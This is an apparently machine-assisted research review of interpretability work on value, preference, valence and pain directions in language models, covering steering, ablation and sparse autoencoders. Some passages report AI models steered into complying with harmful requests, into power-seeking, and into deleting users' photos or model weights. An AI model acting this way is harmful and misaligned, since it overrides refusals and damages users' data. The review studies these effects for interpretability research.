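Value vectors transfer across a wider range of tasks than researchers have yet tried with preference vectors. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2025) extracted two vectors for each of ten Schwartz values, one from responses to ordinary user questions and one from responses under a prompt that told the model to prioritise the value. Each vector was the average activation of responses that expressed the value minus that of responses that didn't. They then steered Qwen2.5-7B with these vectors while it filled in a values questionnaire. Averaged over five languages, the vectors from ordinary questions raised agreement with the target value by 1.74 points on a six-point scale, and the prompted vectors raised it by 2.21. In free-form answers scored out of 10, the gains were 0.98 and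 1.04. The vectors also affected decisions in dilemmas where values conflict. In a text-based game, steering towards power increased power-seeking, while steering towards benevolence reduced it.

The two kinds of vector partly overlapped, and only the shared part arranged the ten values roughly as Schwartz's circle predicts. Prompting added a similar component for every value, and this component had little to do with values. When Han and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B along the average of these components, its compliance with harmful requests on one benchmark rose from 13.3% to 97.2%. They interpret the component as a general tendency to follow instructions.

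Any direction fitted under a persona prompt could pick up the same tendency. Much of the effect should cancel in trait vectors, because the model is following an instruction in both sets of responses. It would not cancel in a direction that compares obedient responses with disobedient ones.

In Qwen, the scores reversed when Gilg and colleagues switched the prompt between Democrat and Republican personas. This suggests that the preference vector, at least in that model, can't simply be a fixed left-right political axis.

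In *Convergent Demographic Utility Hierarchies*, Sainath (2026) fitted utilities to three models' choices between 15 demographic groups, defined by race, gender or both. The models had 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the choices covered eight areas of policy. All three models ranked marginalised groups highest and dominant groups lowest. Adding the separate race and gender gaps overestimated the largest combined gap by 26% to 40%, so the two effects were not simply additive. The ranking already existed in the base models, and post-training made it several times stronger. In the Qwen model above, by contrast, post-training blurred the relations between values.

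A single direction predicted the ranking from neutral sentences about the groups. It aligned substantially with the direction that encodes gender, but not with the one that encodes race. Part of what looks like a utility direction may be a gender direction that happens to predict these models' choices. With only 15 groups and thousands of dimensions, many directions could also reproduce the same order. Testing a persona with the opposite sympathies would help distinguish these possibilities, because the sentences' scores should reverse if the direction tracks how the model ranks the groups and stay the same if it tracks gender.

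## Whether the direction means good, true, likely to succeed or pleasant

A direction that transfers across topics and characters could still represent any of several properties. The tasks an Assistant prefers tend to be decent, involve true statements, lie within the model's abilities and be pleasant to read, so a direction for any one of these properties would predict many of its choices. But the properties don't always occur together. A mortality statistic is true but unpleasant to read, and a model may be able to write a convincing ransom note and still prefer not to. Researchers have found candidate directions for all four properties, mostly in different models and by different methods.

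### Good and true

Lu, Song and Wang (2025) argue in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* that language models represent "good" and "true" along one axis. They gave 175 opinions, such as "Abortion should be a legal option", to Qwen2.5-14B and asked it either to answer A for support or B for opposition, or to rate its support from 0 to 9. They then computed the first principal component of the activations at the last token before the answer. At layer 28, this component explained 26.3% of the variation and correlated at 0.892 with the model's choice, while no other component's correlation reached 0.3. The first components from the two answer formats had a similarity of 0.761. The model's choices and ratings therefore largely share a direction when it judges opinions, but researchers have yet to show this for preferences between tasks.

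Lu and colleagues derived two comparison axes in the same way. For one, the model classified 80 words, such as "gain" and "loss", as positive or negative. For the other, it judged claims about the alphabet as right or wrong, for example that "a" comes before "b". They projected the activations from each task onto both the original axis and that task's own axis, and the two sets of projections correlated at 0.964 for the words and 0.995 for the alphabet. They named the original axis the Valence-Assent Axis because it seemed to cover both how good something is and whether the model accepts a claim.

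These correlations make the axes look more alike than they are. As with the probes for different personas, quite different directions can give similar projections, especially if the activations in a task vary mostly along one line. Lu and colleagues also correlated the axes themselves, entry by entry, and got 0.556 for the words and 0.640 for the alphabet. If these correlations are treated as cosines, the directions are about 56 and 50 degrees apart. Across eight models, the correlations ranged from 0.327 to 0.684 for the words and from 0.382 to 0.804 for the alphabet. The axes therefore overlap substantially but are not identical.

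The common part may be only approval of whatever the prompt puts forward. All three tasks asked for a verdict, and one end of each axis corresponded to the approving verdict (support, positive or right). The models' mistakes favour this reading. Gemma-2 9B got only 51% of the alphabet questions right. Its projections on the axis perfectly separated the claims it called right from those it called wrong, but separated the claims that were actually right from the rest with an AUC of only 0.706. (AUC is the chance that a random item from one group scores higher than a random item from the other, so 0.5 is guessing.) In seven of the eight models, the axis predicted the model's own answers better than it predicted the correct ones. "Assent", the word Lu and colleagues chose, therefore describes the axis better than "true".

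An even more deflationary possibility is that the axis encodes approving words rather than approval. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models leaned towards answering "no" whether "no" expressed agreement or disagreement. In English, replacing lettered answers with "yes" and "no" raised the number of answers on the "no" side by 31% to 203%. Asking whether a policy is harmful would reverse the usual link between word and verdict, because the policy's supporters would have to answer "no", but none of Lu and colleagues' prompts does this.

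Their steering results still count against this possibility. When they asked the model to evaluate controversial statements, such as "Aliens have visited Earth", in its own words and without set answers to choose from, steering moved its conclusions from opposition towards support. Steering also changed any reasoning the model wrote before its answer. For example, the model defended the false claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet by writing that "i" comes before "h". Steering should not have had these effects if the direction represented only a few answer words, but it might well have if the direction represented accepting or rejecting a claim.

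Assent is a less natural reading of the preference vector, because Gilg and colleagues fitted it to activations from single tasks, which mostly contain no claim for the model to accept. However, true claims scored higher on the vector than false ones when they tested it on about 1,000 commonsense claims, half of them false, that both Gemma and Qwen reliably judged correctly. In one version, the user asked the model to say the claim, and in another, the claim appeared as the model's own answer to a question. The difference (Cohen's d) was about 1.9 standard deviations on Gemma and 1.27 on Qwen. If the scores follow bell curves, a random true claim would outscore a random false one about 91% of the time on Gemma and 82% on Qwen.

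To check whether the vector encodes truth, they repeated the test with a compulsive liar, whose persona prompt includes the sentence "Accuracy disgusts you." On Gemma, at the end of the user's message, the difference between true and false claims went from +1.9 for the Assistant to −1.84 for the liar, so false claims scored higher for the liar by almost as much as true ones had for the Assistant. The same claims were true under both prompts, so the vector can't simply encode truth. A better explanation is that the Assistant prefers true statements and the liar prefers false ones.

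The reversal under lying prompts is weaker evidence that the model evaluates anything than the result for harmful tasks under the evil persona. The effect of the lying prompts was smaller on Qwen. The text encoder that Gilg and colleagues used as a baseline separated true claims from false ones about as well as the direction did, and its scores also reversed when the prompt told the model always to lie. The encoder's scores did not reverse for harmful tasks under the evil persona.

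### Likely to succeed

In reinforcement learning, the value of a situation is the reward an agent can expect from that point on. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a similar signal in Qwen3-8B, a direction that represents how likely the model's current approach is to succeed. This sense of "value" differs from how much a model prefers an outcome, since a model could expect to succeed at a task it would never choose.

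They constructed the axis from 300 scripted games, written by another model. In each game, a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 after every attempt. At some point the player discovers the rule and from then on satisfies it at the first try. Jiang and colleagues took the first paragraph after the discovery and computed

v = mean(x after the rule is satisfied) − mean(x before it is satisfied).

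The axis separated the two parts of such paragraphs for 25 new rules, with an AUC above 0.95. But later tokens differ from earlier ones in other ways, such as being closer to the end of the paragraph, so this result alone does not show that the axis represents success.

Better evidence comes from maths. After Qwen had attempted 455 problems from AIME, an American school competition, the researchers asked it whether its answer was correct and filled in "yes" or "no" as the reply. "Yes" had a higher projection on the Value Axis than "no". When they asked whether the answer was *incorrect*, "no" had the higher projection. Steering towards high value likewise produced more "yes" answers to the first question and fewer to the second. The reversed question, a control that Lu and colleagues' experiments lacked, shows that the Value Axis follows the confidence a reply expresses in the answer rather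 than the word "yes".

Solutions containing phrases such as "Wait" or "Actually" also had lower projections onto the axis on average, and the projection dropped sharply just before the model backtracked. Steering towards high value reduced backtracking, and steering towards low value increased it. On coding problems, high-value steering produced shorter programs with fewer comments, while low-value steering produced longer programs with rambling explanations.

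Some results don't fit a pure estimate of success. Correct programs scored higher than copies with their lines shuffled, but they also scored higher than copies in which only the variable names had been shortened to single letters. The renamed copies should run just as well, so the axis must partly respond to how tidy or familiar the code looks. Among ordinary chat prompts, requests to extract data from a text had some of the highest projections, and politically sensitive questions, such as whether Taiwan is part of China, had some of the lowest. The base model showed no such pattern. Post-training may have lowered the model's confidence that it can answer the sensitive questions well, or made it less inclined to answer them at all.

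Jiang and colleagues then tested whether training a preference into the model raises the value it assigns to the preferred thing. They trained 50 versions of Qwen, each to have a favourite word, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the better one more likely. The versions picked their favourite from a list 88% of the time, compared with 27% before training. Yet the favourite had the highest projection of the listed words in only 36.2% of trials, up from 21%. The projection onto the axis therefore reflects the new preference but falls far short of accounting for the choices. The preference also affected unrelated work. When prompted to use their favourite word in variable names, these models wrote code with fewer comments, much as they did under high-value steering.

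After training, the favourite's projection rose in the model's own reply but hardly at all in the user's list of options, where the favourite had the highest projection in 19.3% of trials before training and 20.2% after. Steering an option in the user's list towards high value did not make the model choose it more often. Jiang and colleagues interpret the axis as representing the Assistant's confidence in what it is doing, which would not include options that have so far appeared only in the user's message.

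A second direction from the same games, which the researchers call the boundary axis, did affect choices. It contrasts the whole paragraph after the discovery with the paragraph in which the player makes the discovery. Steering an option in the user's list along this axis raised its selection rate from 37.7% to 44.1%. The researchers suggest that the axis encodes a generic notion of how good something is, meaning how likely it is to earn the user's approval. The preference vector, which changes Gemma's choices when researchers add it to the words of a task, behaves more like the boundary axis than like the Value Axis. The boundary axis and the Value Axis came from the same conversations and differ mainly in which tokens the researchers compared, so such labels are sensitive to how the direction is extracted.

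Success and pleasantness may share a representation. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* (ICML 2026) describes models that learned to navigate a maze whose symbols had no emotional associations. The researchers extracted one vector from rewarded routes and another from punished ones, and the two pointed in nearly opposite directions. The punishment vector promoted words for failure and impossibility, which fits low expected success, but it also aligned with negative emotion concepts. Steering along it caused backtracking, uncertainty, refusals and negative self-reports. The same vectors had these effects on models that had never trained on the maze, so the training seems to have used an existing direction. The paper describes that direction as an estimate of how well things are going relative to the system's goals.

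### Pleasant

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied pleasantness through individual emotions. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories in which characters felt each of 171 emotions, averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. The resulting vectors respond to more than emotional words. Projections onto them changed when the researchers took a message about taking Tylenol for back pain and changed only the dose, from safe to dangerous.

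The researchers then compared the emotion vectors with the model's preferences among 64 activities. The model had to choose between pairs of activities, and they used its choices to give each activity an Elo rating, the kind of score used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. The researchers also asked the model how it would feel about each activity and measured how strongly each emotion vector was active on the words describing it. The "blissful" vector correlated with the ratings at 0.71 and the "hostile" vector at −0.74.

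Steering suggests that the relationship is partly causal. Sofroniew and colleagues added emotion vectors to the words of half the activities and repeated the choices. "Blissful" raised the ratings of those activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had even odds before steering would win about 77% of the time with "blissful" and about 15% with "hostile". Across 35 emotions, each vector's steering effect closely followed its original correlation with preference (r = 0.85).

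Sofroniew and colleagues found that these vectors represent whichever emotion is relevant at a given point in the text, without persistently tracking any one character, including the Assistant. A vector for bliss can therefore respond to a user's wedding or a fictional hero's homecoming. In this way the vectors resemble a shared concept of value, except that adding them to the description of an activity also changes the model's own preferences.

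It is also unclear how far the correlations depend on particular emotions rather than on pleasantness in general. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, mapped emotions in two models, placing emotions further apart the more easily a classifier could distinguish their activations. The maps significantly resembled human ratings of pleasantness and arousal in 36 of the 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B and 17 of the 32 layers of Mistral-7B. They were slightly curved, with neutral text at the bottom of a V and pleasant and unpleasant emotions along its arms. Emotions also differed along many other dimensions. A straight line from unpleasant to pleasant approximates part of this structure reasonably well, but it leaves out much of what distinguishes one emotion from another.

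### Pain directed at the model

In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) tried to isolate pain from other unpleasant states in 25 open-weight models. They wrote sentences about physical, psychological, social, moral and cognitive pain, and controls about states such as fear, anger and harmless bodily sensations. They then subtracted the average activation for the controls from the average for the painful sentences. Sentences about painless injuries scored well below painful ones on the resulting direction, so it is not just a marker of injury.

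Scores along the direction depended strongly on who was suffering. Tagliabue and colleagues applied it to 420 short conversations. On a standardised scale, conversations in which the user insulted, manipulated or rejected the model averaged +0.43, compared with −0.35 for neutral conversations and −0.60 for those in which the user was suffering. Conversations with a user in physical pain scored lowest, at −1.43. Directions for fear and negative emotion instead scored higher for the user's suffering than for harm to the model. To control for wording, the researchers rewrote some insults so that users aimed them at themselves, changing "You're an idiot" to "I'm an idiot". This removed about half of the increase over neutral conversations.

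Tagliabue and colleagues recorded the activations just as the model was about to reply, and they acknowledge that the direction may represent the pain of whoever is speaking at that moment. If so, the same direction could represent a pirate's pain when the model plays a pirate, and the finding may not be evidence that the model represents its own pain.

"Pain" may not be the best name for it either. Steering along the direction mostly made the models describe themselves as worthless failures, with almost no reference to the body. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), a follow-up study, the number of completions with words such as "guilty", "ashamed" or "stupid" rose from 0 to 10 out of 10 as the researchers increased the steering strength. None of the experiment's 160 completions contained words for physical pain, such as "hurt" and "ache". The models also reported the injected state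 no more often than in matched controls.

Tagliabue and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models to stop denying that they had inner states, then let them choose between buttons with described consequences. When steered towards pain, the models pressed buttons that deleted a user's photos, another model's weights or their own weights in 51% to 94% of trials, compared with 0% to 5% without steering. They did so even when pressing the button offered no relief, which is not what one would expect if the direction's pain end were the low end of a preference scale. The researchers conclude that the direction disrupts harm avoidance more than it motivates escape.

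### A good place for anyone

A model steered towards a pleasant state usually writes pleasant words, and it may then base its choices on those words. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, designed an experiment to prevent this. They built a valence vector from passages describing good states, such as contentment and relief, and bad ones, such as dread and frustration. Each model then "visited" two zones with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, six times each, and described its experience there. At the end, it chose which zone to continue in.

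In the fixed-text version, the model wrote every description without steering. Berg and Kaiser then had it process the finished conversation again and added the valence vector only during the visits to one zone. As a model reads, it stores intermediate results for each token in what is called the KV cache, and attention draws on these results later. The same words can therefore leave different traces in the cache. The researchers switched the steering off before the final question and measured the choice by

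m = log p(steered zone) − log p(other zone),

where a margin of 0.69 would mean that the model was twice as likely to name the steered zone. They subtracted the margin from an unsteered reading of the same text, so any remaining difference came from the cache.

Positive steering reliably made five of the seven models more likely to choose the zone, and negative steering made them less likely to choose it. The other two, Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B, did not show a robust effect. When Berg and Kaiser asked which zone the model would rather avoid, the effect reversed in every model that had shown it. This rules out salience as an explanation, because a zone that merely stood out should have been named more often for both questions. Directions for indoor versus outdoor, large versus small and fast versus slow had smaller effects at the same strength.

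Preference training appears to teach a model to use its existing representation of good and bad states when choosing. Berg and Kaiser repeated the analysis on four successive training stages of OLMo-2-32B, using text written under steering. The hidden effect was nearly absent in the base model, small after supervised fine-tuning and close to full strength after DPO. Valence vectors from the different stages had cosines close to 1, so the representation was already present before DPO.

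In the most informative variation, the researchers rewrote the conversation so that a person called Maya visited the zones, and they steered the model only while it processed the passages about her visits. The model's own choice then moved about as much as when it had been the visitor. The ratio of the two effects was 1.08 in OLMo-2-32B, 1.01 in Qwen2.5-32B and 0.99 in Llama-3.1-8B. If the steering had left a record of how the model itself felt during its visits, steering during Maya's visits should have influenced its choice much less.

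In a further experiment, the same conversation included the model's visits and Maya's, and the model predicted the choices of a third person, Sam, who had never been to either zone and whose tastes were not described. Steering changed these predictions at least as much as it changed the model's own choice. The simplest explanation is that steering made the zone itself seem good, and that the model used this judgement whoever was choosing.

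That favours a shared value concept over a private record of the model's own states. The same trace also influences the model's own choices, so it does more than predict other people's tastes. The model did keep some track of who had visited, since its predictions about Maya changed more when her visits were steered, and its own choice changed somewhat more when its own visits were. But a full value concept should also allow one thing to be good for Ana and bad for Ben, and the experiments didn't test this because nobody in them had opposite tastes. Berg and Kaiser suggest that the result for Sam could reflect a failure to reason about what another person knows.

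Pleasantness also differs from what a model seeks. In a separate experiment, Berg and Kaiser gave OLMo-2-32B tools to steer itself or remove steering, without telling it what the steering did. It removed strong negative steering on about 35% of turns, compared with about 7% for random directions and 4% to 5% for positive steering. But after receiving positive steering at full strength, it reapplied that steering in only 13.5% of conversations, not reliably more than the 10% among models that had received no steering. If the model ranked its own states by pleasantness, it should have sought the good ones as well as escaped the bad ones.

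### Angles between the directions

If two of these directions were almost parallel in the same model, their different labels would describe much the same thing. But the angle between them depends heavily on how researchers construct the directions. Tagliabue and colleagues found an average cosine of only 0.21 (about 78 degrees) between pain and negative emotion when they built the pain direction by subtracting controls that included the negative-emotion sentences, which removes much of what the two have in common. When they built both directions against the same neutral sentences, the cosine in the same models was 0.77 (about 40 degrees).

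Directions from different layers are not directly comparable either. Jiang and colleagues used the same method to compute versions of the Value Axis from before and after layer 13 of Qwen3-8B, yet these were nearly at right angles. A fair comparison therefore needs the same model, layer and baseline. As the table shows, the main studies rarely used the same model.

| Direction | What researchers fitted it to | Models |
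|---|---|---|
| Preference vector | Choices between tasks | Gemma-3-27B, Qwen-3.5-122B |
| Valence-Assent Axis | Support for or opposition to opinions | Eight models, including Qwen2.5-32B |
| Value Axis | Success in a guessing game | Mainly Qwen3-8B |
| Emotion vectors | Stories about characters' emotions | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Pain direction | Painful sentences and controls | 25 models, including Gemma-3-27B and Qwen2.5-32B |
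| Valence vector | Passages about good and bad states | Seven models, including Gemma-3-27B and Qwen2.5-32B |

Nobody appears to have measured the angle between the preference vector and any of the other directions in the table. Gemma-3-27B would be a natural place to start, because its preference vector predicts best at layer 32 and Berg and Kaiser applied their valence vector at layer 31. Existing results give a slight reason to expect the two vectors to differ. Adding the preference vector to a task controls Gemma's choices, while the valence vector had no robust hidden effect on them. But the results aren't closely comparable, because the first intervention changed the options themselves and the second changed only the memory of earlier visits.

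Measuring the angles between the directions would only partly answer the question, because Lu and colleagues' axes were more than 50 degrees apart in places and still produced almost identical projections. Researchers would also need to project the same items onto every direction and include items that have some of the properties but not others, such as an unpleasant truth, a comforting lie and a harmful task that the model could easily complete.

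## What steering and ablation show about the direction's part in choice

The evidence so far mostly shows that the preference vector carries information, since Gemma's activations along it predict many of the model's choices. Two further claims are causal: that pushing the activations along the direction is enough to change a choice (sufficiency), and that the model needs the direction to choose as it does (necessity). Researchers have to test these claims separately, and on choices in particular, because a direction can affect something else. For example, Jiang and colleagues used the Value Axis to change how confident Qwen3-8B was in its answers, but could not use it to change which option the model picked.

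### Enough to change a choice, but not needed for it

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) gives a simple case of sufficiency without necessity. Two pathways each contribute a number, and a network picks option A if the sum is positive and option B if it is negative. On one prompt each pathway contributes −0.5, so the network picks B. On another each contributes 1, so it picks A.

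Activation patching copies one pathway's value from the second prompt into the first. The sum becomes 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the network switches to A. Patching either pathway is therefore enough to flip the choice. But deleting either pathway on the first prompt leaves a sum of −0.5, so the network still picks B. Neither pathway is necessary for that choice, because the other also supports B. Patching also changes the sum more than deletion does, by 1.5 rather than 0.5.

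A component's importance can be even harder to detect in real networks. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes backup components that take over only when the usual ones fail. In one case, the backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

### Pushing one task up and the other down

Gilg and colleagues used contrastive steering to test whether the preference vector is sufficient to change Gemma-3-27B's choices. In prompts that offered two tasks, they added the vector to the activations on the words of one task, subtracted it on the words of the other, and recorded which task the model picked. With the vector scaled to at most 6% of the typical length of an activation at layer 23, the share of trials in which Gemma chose the steered task ranged from about 1% to about 99%. They chose the layer using 50 pairs of tasks, measured the effect on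 150 pairs that partly overlapped with those, and settled on the 6% limit after seeing the results. But these decisions are unlikely to explain such a large effect.

Steering had a much weaker effect in the project's earlier report, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*. It shifted the probability of choosing a task by about 17%, even though the model wavered between the tasks in each pair. A random direction of the same length had no measurable effect (−0.8%), so the shift did not come from disturbing the network in general. The difference between the two reports is probably due to the layer. The earlier experiment used a direction from layer 31, where probes predict well, but in the later one, steering worked best at layers 17 to 26 and failed above layer 35.

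Steering only one of the two tasks had about half the effect, with a swing of 0.50 between the strongest negative and positive pushes. When both tasks were benign, a negative push made the Assistant avoid the steered task, but a positive push barely raised its chance of being chosen above 50%. Under the evil persona, the same positive push raised that chance above 70%. Perhaps the Assistant already evaluates benign tasks about as favourably as it can, while the evil persona's evaluations have more room to rise.

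The vector came only from the Assistant's choices, but contrastive steering along it worked under all six prompted personas, with a mean swing of about 0.90. This counts against the descriptive reading. If that reading were right, steering that attracts the Assistant to a task should tend to put the evil persona off it.

A reader of the earlier report suggested that the direction might mark whatever the answer is likely to be about. This is less plausible because the probe was trained on activations from single tasks, when the model was not choosing between tasks. Still, steering on a task's words could make that task stand out, and Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that they have not ruled out every explanation based on salience. Asking Gemma which task it would rather avoid, as Berg and Kaiser did with their zones, would help distinguish preference from salience.

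### Does the push only make the model more obedient?

A persona prompt is an instruction, so the preference vector might only control how closely the model follows it. If so, positive steering under the evil prompt should make the model more likely to choose the harmful task, even when the researchers apply the steering to the benign task.

Gilg and colleagues found that steering moved the evil persona's choices across almost the full range on pairs of one harmful and one benign task. The model picked the benign task whenever they steered toward it. When they moved the persona prompt to an earlier message, to which the model had replied "Understood," the evil persona's rate of choosing the steered task still ranged from 10% to 90%, compared with 6% to 94% when the prompt and the tasks shared a message.

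Obedience is harder to rule out as an explanation for the results from open-ended conversation. When the researchers steered Gemma under the evil prompt and asked it to reflect on itself, a blind judge's rating of how evil it sounded rose from 3.14 to 4.9, on a scale that starts at 1. The Assistant's rating stayed at the bottom of the scale under the same steering, so the vector does not encode evil as such. But a direction that made the model play its assigned character more fully would produce the same pattern. The choice experiments are better evidence against this explanation because steering in them promotes one option at the expense of another.

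### Removing the direction changes almost nothing

To test whether Gemma's choices depend on the preference vector, Gilg and colleagues removed the component along it from every token's activation, at one or more layers, and had Gemma choose again. Its most common choice over three runs matched its original choice on 98% to 99% of pairs, even at layer 23, where steering has its largest effect. Removing a random direction from the same layers changed more choices, leaving between 75% and 96% the same.

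Gilg and colleagues favour the explanation that the computation is distributed, and that enough other directions contribute to a choice for the model to make it without this one. Their probing results support this, since a second probe still predicted preferences on familiar topics after they removed the first direction. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (Bianco and Shiller, 2026) reports a similar spread in Gemma-2-9B. The model chose a number from 1 to 3 to earn points, and the prompt attached pain to 3 or pleasure to 2. Adding a direction that separated pleasure from pain shifted the model's choices between 2 and 3, but when the researchers patched or ablated individual attention heads, the effects appeared to be spread over several heads.

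Another explanation is that removing any single direction from an activation of 5,376 numbers is too small a change to matter. Gilg and colleagues consider this consistent with their data, but it fits poorly with their control, in which removing one random direction changed up to a quarter of choices. Ablating one direction also had an effect in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, where it cut the behaviour from 21 of 50 completions to 9 in one half of the experiment and from 23 to 5 in the other. A narrower version is more plausible, in which preferences may occupy several directions and researchers would have to remove them all at once to see an effect.

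The control is puzzling. Gilg and colleagues suggest that removing a random direction can disrupt directions the model is using, but a random direction should barely overlap with any of them. How much each ablation removes from the activations may matter more. If Gemma's activations have small projections onto the preference vector, removing it barely changes the activations.

A probe's direction can also differ from the direction in which the activation moves when the value it detects changes. Suppose one entry of an activation holds a task's value plus some noise, and a second entry holds the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second entry from the first, so its direction is (1, −1), but raising the task's value changes only the first entry. Ablating (1, −1) replaces both entries with their average, which still contains half the value.

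*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) found this kind of mismatch in three models. It compared a range of directions, from one adjusted for such correlated noise to a plain difference in means, while holding the side effects on unrelated text constant. The concepts tested were truthfulness and sentiment. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the direction that worked best for steering was at least as close to the difference in means as the one that worked best for probing. The paper did not test preferences, but if the same mismatch occurs there, ablating the probe's direction could leave much of the preference signal in place.

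Alternatively, steering may have worked by a route the model does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how a direction can combine two components. One varies with the input but does not affect the output, while the other affects the output but normally stays constant. The first makes the direction readable, and steering along the direction activates the second, so both decoding and steering would work well even though removing the direction might do very little. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), Wu and colleagues have replied that such effects can still be meaningful.

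The danger is greatest when an intervention produces activations the network would not produce by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that this is common across many methods. Researchers could reduce the danger by swapping the two tasks' natural projections onto the preference vector instead of adding a fixed amount. If the swap flipped choices, ordinary differences along the direction would be large enough to affect them. Even then, the vector might not be the only one with this effect. As *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, adding a component that does not affect the output gives a different vector with the same effect.

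### Where the model stores its choice

Gilg and colleagues used patching to find where Gemma represents a choice before generating its answer. They presented the same two tasks in both orders and copied the activation at the end-of-turn token from one run into the other. Patching all layers at once flipped the model's choice in 56.9% of 9,611 prompts. Patching any single layer from 28 to 34 flipped more than half of the choices, while patching a single layer up to 24 or from 35 onward had almost no effect.

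This suggests that later layers read the choice from the end-of-turn token and have finished by layer 35. From that layer on, a probe can still read the preference from the token, but changing the token no longer changes the answer. Steering on the task words works earlier, at layers 17 to 26. Gilg and colleagues tentatively suggest that the model evaluates each task as it processes the words, gathers the result at the end-of-turn token and then reads it from there. The preference vector would matter most in the first step.

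The researchers varied the prompt that received the patch to see what the token stores. Patching between the two orders flipped about 84% of choices in this smaller sample. This fell to about 75% when they renamed the tasks from A and B to 1 and 2, and to about 31% when they replaced both tasks with unrelated ones. They conclude that the token stores both the position and the identity of the chosen task.

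Some choices flipped even when the original tasks were gone, which is fairly direct evidence that Gemma stores a position. The evidence that it stores a task's identity is less clear. If Gemma prefers the same task in either order, both runs should store the same task, and copying that information across should leave the choice unchanged. Still, the fall from 84% to 31% shows that the stored signal depends on the tasks in some way. A stored position could also help explain the ablation result, because a signal for "the first task" need not lie along a direction that measures how much the model prefers a task.

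### A better probe that hardly steers

On Qwen-3.5-122B, the direction predicts preferences very well, but steering with it has almost no effect. At the layer where the probe worked best, its predictions correlated with utilities at 0.946, compared with 0.874 for Gemma at the layer used for steering. Contrastive steering produced a swing of only 0.06 on Qwen, against 0.94 on Gemma. Steering Qwen up to 40 times harder gave swings between 0.05 and 0.17, with no consistent increase.

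Gilg and colleagues suspect that steering failed on Qwen-3.5-122B because of the model's architecture. Qwen is a mixture-of-experts model, so each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The router reads the same activations that steering changes, so steering can send a token to different experts and disrupt the computation it was meant to influence. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) found in *RARE* that steering mixture-of-experts models worked much better when they kept the original routing. Routing can also change what a model writes. In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) forced a smaller Qwen model to process a colon in computer code with the experts it normally uses for clock times, and the model continued with digits. Neither result shows that routing caused the failure on Qwen-3.5-122B, but repeating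 the experiment with the routing held fixed would test that directly.

Another candidate explanation, which does not depend on the architecture, is the mismatch between probing and steering. Using a difference in means might help, but *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that neither that nor a probe's direction reliably changed how often a model answered correctly, although the probe could predict when the model would succeed. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) documents that steering vectors are also unreliable for many other behaviours.

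The Qwen experiment may also have missed the right layers. It was a pilot with ten pairs of tasks and six layers, at 25%, 50%, 58%, 69%, 79% and 90% of the model's depth. Gemma's best layers for steering, 17 to 26 out of 62, lie between about 27% and 42% of its depth. If Qwen's best layers are at similar depths, they lie between the first two layers tested. The stronger pushes were all at 79% depth, well past the point where steering stops working on Gemma. The pilot therefore gives little reason to think that Qwen's preference direction has no influence on its choices.

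## Feature splitting and how finely a value is divided

Removing the preference vector hardly changed Gemma's choices, which suggests that several directions contribute to them. Sparse autoencoders appear to provide a list of such directions, but the number related to a value such as honesty depends partly on how long researchers allow the list to be. Researchers therefore can't use that number to determine whether the model represents the value once or separately for each situation.

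### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activations of an existing language model. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied one to a language model with a single layer. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, turns an activation x into a list of feature strengths:

f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c).

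Here W is a matrix of weights, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation by adding up one direction per feature, each multiplied by that feature's strength:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each direction d has length 1, and the full set of directions is called the dictionary. The dictionary usually has far more entries than the activation has numbers. Bricken and colleagues studied activations of 512 numbers each, with dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 features.

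Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σf.

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activation. The second penalizes the total strength of the features, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty drives most features to zero on any given token, so a person can often work out what a feature represents by reading the passages where it is active. The directions need a fixed length because the autoencoder could otherwise halve the penalty by halving every f and doubling every d.

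Bricken and colleagues found that features divide as the dictionary grows, which they called feature splitting. Their dictionary of 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. The dictionary of 4,096 had three: one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits, and one for strings that encode readable text. The dictionary of 16,384 had many more base64 features. Some of these divisions matched differences in the model's predictions. For example, the digit feature made a digit less likely to come next than the letter feature did.

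Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would recover an ideal set of "true features", which smaller dictionaries summarise. If so, researchers could count a model's values by making the dictionary large enough. But the sparsity penalty can also produce narrow features when the model has a general one.

### Why a larger dictionary prefers narrower features

Suppose a model represents honesty along a direction h, and adds a second direction m whenever the honesty concerns medical advice. Both directions have length 1, and they are at right angles. When the model gives honest medical advice, its activation is h + m (ignoring everything else it represents).

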